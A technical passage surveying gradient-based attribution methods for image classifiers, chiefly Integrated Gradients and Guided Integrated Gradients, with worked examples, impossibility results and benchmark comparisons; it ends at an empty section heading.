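All of these properties hold for any path method whose path, straight or not, does not depend on the model. Take F = a·b, with a baseline of 0 for both features and an input of a = 2, b = 2, so the score rises from 0 to 4. On the straight path, each feature has an average gradient of 1 and gets an attribution of 2. If a rises first, its gradient stays at 0 because b is still 0, so a gets 0 and b gets 4. Symmetry rules out this second result because it requires equal attributions for two features that can be swapped without changing the model's output, provided they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline.

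Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims, and restores uniqueness by adding further axioms. The original claim never ruled out methods that average over several paths. One of these, the Shapley value from game theory, raises the features one at a time and averages the results over every possible order. For min(a, b) at a = 1, b = 3, it gives each feature 0.5, while Integrated Gradients gives all of the score to a, the smaller one. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

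"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports using Integrated Gradients to find a defect in a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target. Several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to a design that did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. This is good evidence that the maps can help in debugging, although the clue was only that some attributions were equal, which did not depend on their size being meaningful.

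### A limit on complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that methods with two of these properties can fail at a task for which people often use them, inferring how a model behaves. Their theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value. Its premises are:

- The method is complete. If it uses several baselines, the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the average score at the baselines.
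- The method is linear.
- The model may be any member of a moderately rich class, in which behaviour near the input does not determine behaviour farther away. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The user wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score, and the baseline is not confined to that neighbourhood.

Under these premises, no rule that uses the attributions to decide whether a model has a property can guarantee better results than random guessing. A coin toss correctly identifies half of the models that have the property and half of those that lack it, so its two success rates add up to 1. For any rule based on the attributions, the two rates add up to at most 1 in the worst case.

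Two models with a single feature show why. Both score 0 at the baseline x' = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. The first computes F(x) = x. The second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls in a straight line to 1. A complete method must attribute 1 to x in both cases, but raising x slightly above 1 would increase the first score and, if the decline continues, reduce the second. The argument extends to many features because a model can be a sum of such one-feature functions, and by linearity its map is then the sum of their maps.

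The theorem concerns the worst case, so Integrated Gradients may still do better than chance on the networks people train in practice. The method is also still complete, meaning that its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients or Grad-CAM, because they are not complete. They may still be inaccurate, but the plain gradient would distinguish the two models above, with values of 1 and −2.

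Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first. They found that once the task is defined, running the model repeatedly can outperform complex attribution methods. For example, someone who wants to know whether a darker ear would lower the score for "dog" can darken the ear and run the network again.

Two other papers accept the theorem and look for ways around it. *Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method designed without completeness or linearity, so its scores need not add up to a prediction. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the method, but its reliability still has to be shown by other means. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, and that it is unsurprising for a linear explanation to fail on a highly nonlinear model. It presents an impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated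 features, and a positive result for methods that assign a single number to a whole group.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to feature rankings. If two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. A ranking without ties then cannot both match every model and stay the same across them. This result concerns retrained models, whereas the 2024 theorem applies even to a single model.

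### Choosing the baseline

A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of exactly 0, because x_i − x'_i is 0. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets 0. If a classifier recognises a black beetle on white paper by its colour, the beetle's black pixels still get no attribution, and any attribution goes to the paper and other lighter pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that using a zero baseline, the default in many implementations, conflates a feature's importance to the model with its difference from zero.

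Averaging the maps from a black and a white baseline partly fixes this. Suppose a pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and contributes −2 times its value to the score, so darkening it raises the score. If the pixel is black in the photograph, its attribution is 0 with the black baseline and 2 with the white one, which average to 1. If it is mid-grey (0.5), its attributions are −1 and 1, which average to 0. For a model that is just a weighted sum of pixels, averaging the two maps is the same as using a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels always get zero instead of black ones. Averaging over many random-noise baselines has the same effect if their pixels are mid-grey on average. In a deep network, the two attributions may not cancel exactly, because the gradients differ between the two paths.

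Expected Gradients instead averages over baselines drawn from the training data. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that this often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. One likely reason is that backgrounds differ between photographs, so few background pixels match the baselines. Using the average of the training data as a single baseline takes less computation, but averaging thousands of photographs produces a blur that doesn't resemble any of them.

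Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the input's score. They noted that the baseline should also contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope could be altered almost imperceptibly to score zero for "elephant", but if it were used as the baseline, the map could reflect peculiarities of the altered photograph. They considered both a black image and random noise suitable, and preferred black because the resulting map can show edges more cleanly.

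In some fields, no input is free of information. On a chest X-ray, for example, black usually means air, which can be a finding. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers counterfactual baselines for medical images. Such a baseline differs from the patient's image only in the features responsible for the prediction. The paper proves that if the baseline is perfect, all the attribution falls on those features. This follows from the formula, which gives every unchanged pixel 0. Producing such a baseline is the hard part, and any error in it carries over into the map.

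The choice of baseline can also define what the attributions explain, which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes as a possible advantage of choosing one explicitly. With a black baseline, the attributions explain why the input's score differs from that of a black image, whereas a photograph of a cat makes them explain the difference from that photograph's score. Maps made with different baselines can disagree without either being wrong, so a published map is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated.

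### Why the maps are speckled

Integrated Gradients maps of photographs often contain scattered bright pixels far from the object. Researchers have blamed the choice of baseline, errors from using too few steps, and sharp bends in the score as the input changes. Kapishnikov and colleagues identified the straight path from the baseline to the input as another cause.

Suppose the score is F = a + 10·(b − c), where a is a pixel on the object and b and c are background pixels. In the photograph, a = 1 and b = c = 0.5, and the baseline is black. Along the straight path, b and c stay equal and cancel out, so only a changes the score, from 0 to 1. But Integrated Gradients assigns 1 to a, 5 to b and −5 to c. These attributions add up to 1, so completeness holds, but the two background pixels dominate the map.

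Kapishnikov and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a real network. Along the path, the gradient was about ten times as large as the rate at which the score changed, so most of it pointed in directions that the path did not take. They explain that the gradient is large because any image on the path has almost identical neighbors with much higher or lower scores.

Gradients at different steps tend to be correlated, so large gradients cancel less than they would if their signs changed at random. Kapishnikov and colleagues showed this correlation for a photograph of a house finch by comparing the gradients at three positions with those along the rest of the path. If the gradients in the example were independent and each either +10 or −10, 100 of them would usually average about 1 in size, giving b an attribution of about 0.5 instead of 5. More steps make the sum more precise but don't remove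 the speckle caused by correlated gradients.

Whether this speckle is an error depends on what the map is for. In the example, changing only b or only c would change the model's score a great deal. A map without these two bright pixels would look cleaner and better describe what changed the score along the path from the black baseline, but it would hide the model's sensitivity to them.

### SmoothGrad

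An earlier remedy, *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. The idea is that gradients fluctuate with tiny changes to the image, because training rewards correct classification rather than smooth gradients, and that averaging removes these fluctuations. According to *Saliency Maps*, SmoothGrad's developers suggest adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and using about 50 copies, since more bring little improvement.

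SmoothGrad works with any gradient-based method. Its developers combined it with Integrated Gradients and with guided backpropagation, and reported that the maps became more visually coherent, which doesn't show that they are more faithful. Combining it with Integrated Gradients also takes a lot of computation, since 50 noisy copies with 100 steps each require 5,000 backward passes. The resulting map explains the average score of many noisy versions of a photograph instead of the score of the photograph itself.

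Adding noise to the input can also introduce noise into the saliency map, which SmoothGrad is meant to reduce. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, a dark pixel with a value of 0.05 falls below 0 in about 37 per cent of the copies. The network never saw such values in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the effect of these out-of-range samples inherent noise and estimates that it makes up as much as 12.62 per cent of a SmoothGrad map. It adapts the sampling to reduce this effect.

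### Other baselines along the path, and other paths

A photograph at 10 per cent brightness may be unlike anything in the training data, so the gradients there can be arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as a weakness of the straight line from a zero baseline, and suggests that a path from a blurred copy of the image could stay closer to the training data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that even when both endpoints are physically possible states of a system, a straight line between them can pass through states that make no physical sense.

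Researchers have therefore proposed many other paths. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. Guided Integrated Gradients chooses each step based on the model's gradients. Completeness can't be used to choose the best path, because the attributions add up to the same total along every path between the same two endpoints.

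*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) proposes building the path from distributions of inputs rather than individual images. It notes that methods such as Expected Gradients still evaluate the model on one image at a time and average the results afterwards.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples baselines from along the path to reduce speckle with less computation than Expected Gradients. If the samples are spread evenly over the straight line, this is the same as multiplying each gradient by its position t before adding them up, so gradients near the input count more than those near the original baseline. This weighting makes the method depend less on dark, unfamiliar images, but it brings back some of the saturation problem. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, all the nonzero gradients lie in the first half of the path, so the attribution falls from 1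 to 0.25.

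## Guided Integrated Gradients: letting the model choose the path

Guided Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line between the baseline and the input with a path that depends on the model. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients towards their values in the input. Kapishnikov and colleagues designed it to reduce the speckle that Integrated Gradients accumulates along the straight line. It is unrelated to guided backpropagation, despite the similar name.

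An ordinary path method sets its route from the baseline and the input alone, so it feeds the same series of images to every model. Kapishnikov and colleagues use the term adaptive path method for one that also uses the model to set the route. Both kinds calculate attributions in the same way:

attribution of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i · dγ_i/dt dt

Here γ(t) is the image at position t along the path, and dγ_i/dt is the rate at which feature i changes. On the straight line this rate is always x_i − x'_i, which gives Integrated Gradients. On a guided path the rate is zero for most features most of the time, and a feature gains attribution only while it changes.

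### The noise objective

Kapishnikov and colleagues wanted the path that minimizes this quantity:

noise = Σ_i ∫₀¹ | ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i · dγ_i/dt | dt

The noise is the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions along the path. The signed contributions add up to F(x) − F(x'), because every path method is complete. The noise is therefore at least |F(x) − F(x')|, and any excess comes from contributions that cancel.

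Finding the best path would require the gradient at every possible image, which is infeasible. Kapishnikov and colleagues instead use a greedy approximation that takes the step adding the least noise at each point, without looking ahead.

Changing the path helps only if the gradient differs between images. The model F = a + 10·(b − c), used earlier to illustrate speckle, has the gradient (1, 10, −10) everywhere. Every path from black to the photograph gives the attributions 1, 5 and −5, so the guided map would contain the same two bright background pixels as the ordinary one. In a deep network, a pixel's gradient depends on the other pixels, so the order in which the pixels change can affect the map.

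### The algorithm

The published pseudocode takes the number of steps, T, and the fraction of features to move at a time, p. Kapishnikov and colleagues used 10 per cent for p, and 200 steps in their experiments.

1. Start at the baseline with all attributions at zero. Add up the absolute differences between the baseline and the input to get the total distance.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
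3. Among the features that have not reached their final values, select the fraction p with the smallest absolute gradients.
4. Move the selected features towards their final values, each by the same fraction of its remaining distance, until the image has covered 1/T of the total distance.
5. If moving them all the way does not cover that much, set them to their final values and select the next group using the same gradient.
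6. Add to each feature's attribution the distance it moved multiplied by its gradient.
7. Return to step 2 until the image equals the input.

Suppose ten pixels must each rise from 0 to 1, so the total distance is 10. With 20 steps, each step covers 0.5, so the algorithm moves one pixel halfway, then computes a new gradient and may pick a different pixel. With only five steps, each step covers 2, so the algorithm moves two pixels all the way and chooses both from the same gradient. Taking more steps and selecting a smaller fraction of the pixels at a time bring the result closer to the exact guided path.

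Halfway along the straight path that Integrated Gradients takes from a black image, the whole photograph appears at half brightness. At the same point on a guided path, some pixels already have their final colours while others are still black or nearly so. The pixels that affect the model's output least tend to appear first.

Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients compute about the same number of gradients for the same number of steps. But Integrated Gradients can run faster on parallel hardware, because all 200 images on the straight line are known in advance and the network can process them together. On a guided path, each new image depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the steps for a single photograph must run one after another, though the network can still process several photographs at once.

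### Comparison with the Shapley value

Small models show how the greedy rule changes attributions, but judging the change requires something to compare it with. One candidate is the Shapley value, which averages over every order of raising the features one at a time. For two features that both go from 0 to 1, the Shapley value of a is

½ · [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ · [F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

The first bracket is the effect of switching a on before b, and the second is the effect of switching a on after b. An exact calculation for n features needs the model's score for all 2^n combinations. That is more than a billion scores for 30 features, so nobody can do it for the individual pixels of a photograph.

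The result also depends on what replaces an absent feature. The formula above uses the baseline value, an approach that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the single-reference value function. Other versions average over values from a reference distribution, or over values that are likely given the features that are present, and can give different Shapley values for the same model and input. The Shapley value is therefore a useful comparison rather than the correct answer. The comparison is appropriate here because Kapishnikov and colleagues defined the ideal attribution as an average over all paths and likened it to Shapley values.

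For the model F = a + 3ab(1 − a), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the gradient is 1 + 3b(1 − 2a) with respect to a and 3a(1 − a) with respect to b. Along the straight line from baseline to input, a and b are always equal and both gradients average 0.5, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.5.

At the start of the guided path, the gradients are 1 for a and 0 for b, so b moves first. Its gradient stays at 0 while a is 0, so b reaches 1 with no attribution. Then a moves and gets the entire rise in the score from 0 to 1, which makes the attributions (1, 0). The Shapley values are also (1, 0), because switching b on changes nothing whether a is on or off. Integrated Gradients gives b half the score only because b has an effect while a is partly on.

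In the model F = a + 0.5b(1 − a), the gradient is 1 − 0.5b for a and 0.5(1 − a) for b. Along the straight line these average 0.75 and 0.25, which are the Integrated Gradients attributions. The guided path again moves b first, because its gradient of 0.5 is smaller than a's gradient of 1. This time, moving b raises the score to 0.5, and moving a adds the remaining 0.5. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over this order and the reverse, in which a raises the score to 1 and b adds nothing, so it matches Integrated Gradients.

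| Model | Integrated Gradients | Guided path | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + 3ab(1 − a) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| a + 0.5b(1 − a) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |

So the greedy rule can move attributions towards the Shapley value or away from it. When it moves features one after another, it follows only one of the orders that the Shapley value averages, and a small gradient at the start does not make that order fair. In a + 0.5b(1 − a), the algorithm moves b while a is still 0, which is when b has its largest effect.

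The noise objective does not single out one path either. In a + 0.5b(1 − a), neither gradient is negative between the baseline and the input, so no contributions cancel and the noise is 1 on every path that only raises the features. The straight line is as good as any other path by this measure, but the guided path gives a different map.

For the function a + 3ab(1 − a), the guided path is noisier than the straight line. Its noise is about 1.67, compared with 1.50 on the straight line and a minimum of 1 on the path that moves a first. The guided path moves b first, which adds no noise itself but makes the gradient with respect to a fall from 4 to −2 as a increases, instead of staying at 1. The published algorithm does not guarantee an optimal path, although *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) describes Guided Integrated Gradients as finding one and then integrating along it.

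### Anchors

A guided path can stray far from the straight line. If features move one at a time, it can be up to √N times as long, where N is the number of features. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is about 388 times. Kapishnikov and colleagues give two reasons to stay closer to the line. A long path is more likely to cross images unlike anything in the training data, and a shorter one can take less computation to approximate.

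Guided Integrated Gradients therefore adds to the noise objective a penalty for distance from the straight line, and uses anchors to approximate this combined objective. An anchored path must return to the straight line at K evenly spaced points, which divide the line into K + 1 segments. The algorithm computes a guided path within each segment and adds up the attributions. With K = 0 the path is free, and as K grows the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

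For a + 0.5b(1 − a), one anchor forces the path through (0.5, 0.5). In the first half, b gains 0.25 and a gains 0.375. In the second half, b gains 0.125 and a gains 0.25. The total attributions are 0.625 for a and 0.375 for b, halfway between those from the guided path without anchors and those from the straight line. Anchors also allow some parallel computation in principle, because the start of every segment is known in advance.

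More anchors are not always better, because an anchor can fall in a high-gradient region that the method is meant to avoid, and the path must then pass through it.

### Which axioms survive

Guided Integrated Gradients keeps completeness and both parts of sensitivity. It also keeps implementation invariance, because its path depends on the model only through the gradients.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also proved that Guided IG preserves symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the model and have the same value at some point on the path, their gradients there are equal, so the greedy rule selects both or neither. Two such features therefore stay equal along the whole path if they have the same baseline value and the same input value, and they receive equal attributions. For F = ab with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each feature gets 0.5.

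This symmetry depends on an exact tie between a and b. If the input is (1, 1.01), b gets slightly ahead of a at the start. The gradient with respect to b equals a, which is now the smaller of the two, so the exact guided path moves b all the way first, and a gets nearly all of the score of 1.01. At the input (1.01, 1), b gets nearly all of the score instead. Integrated Gradients gives both features 0.505 in both cases. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, proved that if the model's gradient varies smoothly enough, an Integrated Gradients map cannot change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The product ab satisfies their condition, so the example shows that the guided method has no such guarantee.

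If a classifier gives a picture and its mirror image the same score, the map of the mirrored picture should be the mirrored map. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* warns that adaptive path methods do not automatically have this geometric symmetry. The greedy rule does preserve it in its exact form, because mirroring the picture also mirrors the gradients and so the order in which the pixels move.

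The property that fails is additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of models. Integrated Gradients follows the same path for every model, so the map of a sum is the sum of the maps. A guided path can change when the models are combined:

| Model | Guided path | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ab + 0.1a | (1.1, 0) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| 0.3b | (0, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |
| ab + 0.1a + 0.3b | (0.1, 1.3) | (0.6, 0.8) |

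In ab + 0.1a, the starting gradients are 0.1 for a and 0 for b, so b moves first and a receives the full attribution of 1.1. Adding 0.3b to the function raises the starting gradient of b to 0.3, so a now moves first and receives only 0.1, while b receives 1.3. Adding the separate guided maps for ab + 0.1a and 0.3b would instead give 1.1 for a and 0.3 for b, making a's attribution the larger one.

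This matters when people combine maps. With Integrated Gradients, a developer can average the maps of several networks to explain their average score, or subtract the "cat" map from the "dog" map to explain the difference between the two scores. The guided method requires computing a new map for the average or difference.

### Whether the theorems about linear methods still apply

Lundstrom and colleagues corrected the 2017 claim that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms. The claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes the total cost never falls as demand grows, but a network's score can fall as a pixel gets brighter. They repaired the claim by adding a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls on the way from the baseline to the input.

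For models with a continuous gradient, they proved that the methods satisfying this condition, completeness, linearity and zero attribution for irrelevant features are exactly the averages over paths that move each feature only in one direction. The choice of paths may depend on the input and the baseline, but not on the model. Guided Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these conditions except linearity, so the theorem does not cover it. Lundstrom and colleagues mention the method only as one way to reduce noise and do not criticise it.

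The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what complete and linear methods can reveal about a model's behaviour near the input. As stated, it does not cover the guided method, which is not linear, but the examples behind it still apply. With only one feature, only one path runs from the baseline to the input without turning back. The guided method therefore gives that feature an attribution of 1 both in the model that keeps rising at x = 1 and in the one that has started to fall there. The same holds for any sum of one-feature functions, because each gradient depends only on its own feature and the order of movement has no effect. Giving up linearity therefore loses a useful property without making the attributions a safer guide to what a small change in the input would do.

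### The closed-path test

To test the method without human annotations, Kapishnikov and colleagues used paths that start and end at the same image. They defined a feature's true attribution as its average attribution over all possible paths. The attributions from a closed path and its reverse cancel, so the true attribution of every feature is zero in this test.

The test used 200 ImageNet photographs and, for each, 50 routes of the form A → B → C → A, where A is the photograph and B and C are random points. Each method's error was the mean squared difference between zero and the summed attributions from the three segments. The guided method had about a fifth of the error of Integrated Gradients on MobileNet, a quarter on Inception, and just over a quarter on ResNet.

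The test has two weaknesses. A method that gave every pixel zero on every segment would score perfectly, so the test favors small attributions, which the noise objective is designed to produce. The result also depends on the shape of the route. On a route from A to B and straight back, Integrated Gradients always has zero error because it follows the same line in both directions, but the guided method may not, because its path back can differ from its path out. For the function a + 0.5b(1 − a), the guided method gives a and b attributions of (0.5, 0.5) from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and (−1, 0) on the way back, which sum to (−0.5, 0.5) instead of zero.

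### Localization AUC and the Softmax Information Curve

One of the two scores used in the main experiments, the localization AUC (area under the curve), measures how well the attributions predict which pixels lie in the region that human annotators marked. It equals the chance that a random pixel inside the region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Maps score higher when they cover the whole object evenly and keep the background dark, so a map that marks only a bird's beak loses points even if the beak alone determined the prediction.

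The Softmax Information Curve (SIC) scores a map without using annotations. It first reveals only the parts of the picture that the map ranks highest, then gradually adds more, recording the model's probability for the class as it does so. A map scores well if the probability rises early, which happens when a small, highly ranked part of the picture is enough for the prediction. Maps that highlight connected regions probably also score better, since a network trained on ordinary photographs may not recognise an object from scattered pixels.

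Kapishnikov and colleagues tested about 4,000 ImageNet photographs on each of three networks, 5,000 photographs from Open Images, and 165 retina images on a network that detects diabetic eye disease. For ImageNet and Open Images, they kept only photographs whose annotated class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes. They also included an edge detector, which scores each pixel by its average difference in brightness from its eight neighbours and doesn't use the model.

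XRAI, a 2019 method, divides a picture into segments and combines the pixel attributions within each one, which reduces the effect of isolated bright pixels. Those attributions must come from another method, such as Integrated Gradients or Guided Integrated Gradients. The localization AUC figures below use a black baseline for the methods that need one.

| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images | Retinas |
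|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.611 | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient | 0.614 | 0.634 | 0.650 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.629 | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.652 | 0.662 | 0.663 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.705 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
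| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| XRAI with Integrated Gradients | 0.731 | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with guided, no anchors | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.718 | 0.630 |

On everyday photographs, the guided method clearly improves on Integrated Gradients, partly because Integrated Gradients scored so low to begin with. On MobileNet, Integrated Gradients beat the edge detector by only 0.018. On Open Images, the edge detector scored higher than Integrated Gradients, and the unanchored guided method beat the edge detector by only 0.024.

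Grad-CAM scored higher than the guided method on all three ImageNet networks (0.776 against 0.705 on MobileNet, for example). Its broad patches suit a score that rewards covering the object. On Open Images the guided method scored higher, with 0.630 against 0.474. A score below 0.5 means that Grad-CAM ranked the background above the object slightly more often than not. This is surprising for a method with a good record at finding objects, and may reflect how Grad-CAM works with that network more than how it works in general.

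The largest failure was on the retina images. Without anchors, the guided method scored 0.619, below the edge detector and far below the 0.833 of Integrated Gradients. Ten anchors raised its score to 0.850, 20 to 0.863 and 40 to 0.865. Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that the method relies on anchors for these images, but did not establish why. They recommended 20 as a reasonable default after seeing these same results, so the 0.863 partly reflects a setting chosen to suit the data. Someone applying the method to a new kind of image cannot know in advance how many anchors it needs.

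The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. On Open Images, unanchored Guided Integrated Gradients beat Integrated Gradients by 0.073 with a black baseline but by only 0.007 when results were averaged over two random baselines. On the retinal images, with random baselines, Guided Integrated Gradients with 20 anchors scored 0.792 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.791.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image with SmoothGrad often improved scores more than changing the path did. On MobileNet, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad scored 0.742, compared with 0.705 for Guided Integrated Gradients alone. Adding the guided path to SmoothGrad raised the score only to 0.745, and Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that the two techniques remove the same noise. With 20 anchors, the combination reached 0.767. On the retina images, smoothing lowered the Integrated Gradients score from 0.833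 to 0.637, perhaps because the relevant signs of disease are small.

For the Softmax Information Curve, the researchers averaged over a black and a white baseline for methods that needed a baseline. They did not report this metric for the retina images.

| Method | ImageNet, MobileNet | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.405 | 0.537 |
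| Integrated Gradients | 0.402 | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.411 | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.659 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.423 | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.634 |
| Guided, 40 anchors | 0.453 | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with Integrated Gradients | 0.671 | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with guided, 40 anchors | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.866 |

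Grad-CAM's lead on ImageNet is much larger here, at 0.691 against 0.453 on MobileNet. Most of the benefit seems to come from working with regions instead of pixels. On MobileNet, the guided method with 40 anchors improved on Integrated Gradients by 0.051, whereas applying XRAI to Integrated Gradients added 0.269. On Open Images, the guided method without anchors did worse than Integrated Gradients.

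With 20 anchors, Guided Integrated Gradients beat the edge detector, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and the blur method on every dataset and both scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues' statement that their method outperforms related methods in nearly every experiment is therefore accurate for this version, unless Grad-CAM counts as a related method.

### Later comparisons

*COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) compares seven saliency methods on five image datasets, with two convolutional and two transformer architectures. Its score combines two requirements. If an altered picture, such as a mirrored or brightened copy, gets the same prediction, the map should stay the same, except that it should be mirrored if the picture was. If the prediction changes, because the picture was altered or the model was trained further, the map should change too. The paper compares maps using a standard measure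 of image similarity and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, so a method has to do well on both to score highly.

Grad-CAM had the highest overall score, at 64.66 per cent. Integrated Gradients scored 61.33 per cent and its guided version 54.73 per cent, the second-lowest result. The guided method scored higher than Integrated Gradients in only one of the 20 combinations of dataset and architecture in the results table, a transformer classifying bird species. Daroya and colleagues also compared the maps of partly trained models with the map of the finished model. The maps grew more similar to the final one as accuracy rose for Grad-CAM and for LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one input. They found no significant relationship between accuracy and similarity for the guided method.

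These results are valuable because the researchers were not promoting any of the seven methods, but the score measures stability and responsiveness, not whether a map marks the right pixels. A measure of visual similarity may also favour Grad-CAM's smooth patches over fine dots. Still, Guided IG's greedy rule may explain its low score, because the rule can reverse the order of two pixels after a tiny change.

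A 2026 comparison gives a more favourable picture. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* tested ten methods with insertion and deletion, which add or remove pixels in order of attribution and track the model's confidence. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives a measure called DiffID, for which higher is better. The results include the paper's own method, Spectral Integrated Gradients:

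| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients | Guided | Blur | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.363 | 0.546 | 0.521 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Pets, InceptionV3 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.253 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.259 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| Flowers, InceptionV3 | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.256 | 0.282 |
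| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.347 | 0.378 |

The guided method clearly beat Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, where Kapishnikov and colleagues had also tested it. On pictures of pets and flowers the two were close, except on VGG16, where the guided method did worse. Blur Integrated Gradients, which had mostly lost to the guided method in the 2021 experiments, beat it in eight of the nine rows. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on the dataset, the network and the score. These results come from a paper promoting a competing method, which is a reason for caution about the exact margins.

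Scores based on removing pixels also have problems. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined several of these scores using one small network, four saliency methods and an edge detector. The edge detector scored worse than most of the saliency methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but it was one of the two best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas destroys little information.

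The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank the same on every picture and 0 if the rankings are random. Their highest value was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. They did not test the guided method, and they warned against generalising from one network. But their finding suggests that the method with the best average may not be the best for a particular photograph.

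### Successor methods

Several later methods try to correct weaknesses of the guided path, such as patchwork images that may be unlike anything the model saw in training. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a generative model that represents each realistic image as a point in a compressed space. The method follows the shortest curved route between the baseline and the input in that space. The paper reports maps that make more sense to viewers and are harder to manipulate deliberately. In the 2026 comparison, however, the method's scores were all within 0.025 of Integrated Gradients' scores. Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients combines this approach with greedy pixel selection, and another method uses a diffusion model to keep the images realistic.

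Other methods choose the path differently. IG² does the opposite of the guided method and follows steep gradients to avoid saturated regions. Adversarial Gradient Integration starts from images altered to change the prediction. Salient Manipulation Path searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels, and it scored higher than the guided method in eight of the nine combinations in the 2026 comparison. Stick-breaking Path Integration averages over many random paths, which is conceptually closer to the Shapley value.

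Another approach keeps the path but changes what the method adds up. *Strengthening Interpretability* examines one such technique, IDGI, which removes the part of each step that contributes nothing to the change in the score. Without IDGI, that part still adds positive and negative amounts to individual pixels, and these cancel only in the total. IDGI works with any path, including the guided one.

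Spectral Integrated Gradients goes back to a path that does not depend on the model, only on the input and the baseline, so it keeps the additivity that the guided method lost. It splits the difference between the two images by singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a grid of numbers into simpler patterns, and adds the strongest patterns first. In natural photographs, broad shapes therefore appear before fine texture. In the paper's timings, the method took only about 16 per cent longer than Integrated Gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* acknowledges that a good rule for building the path does not guarantee a faithful map, and notes that the straight line has no such guarantee either.

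## The 2018 randomization tests

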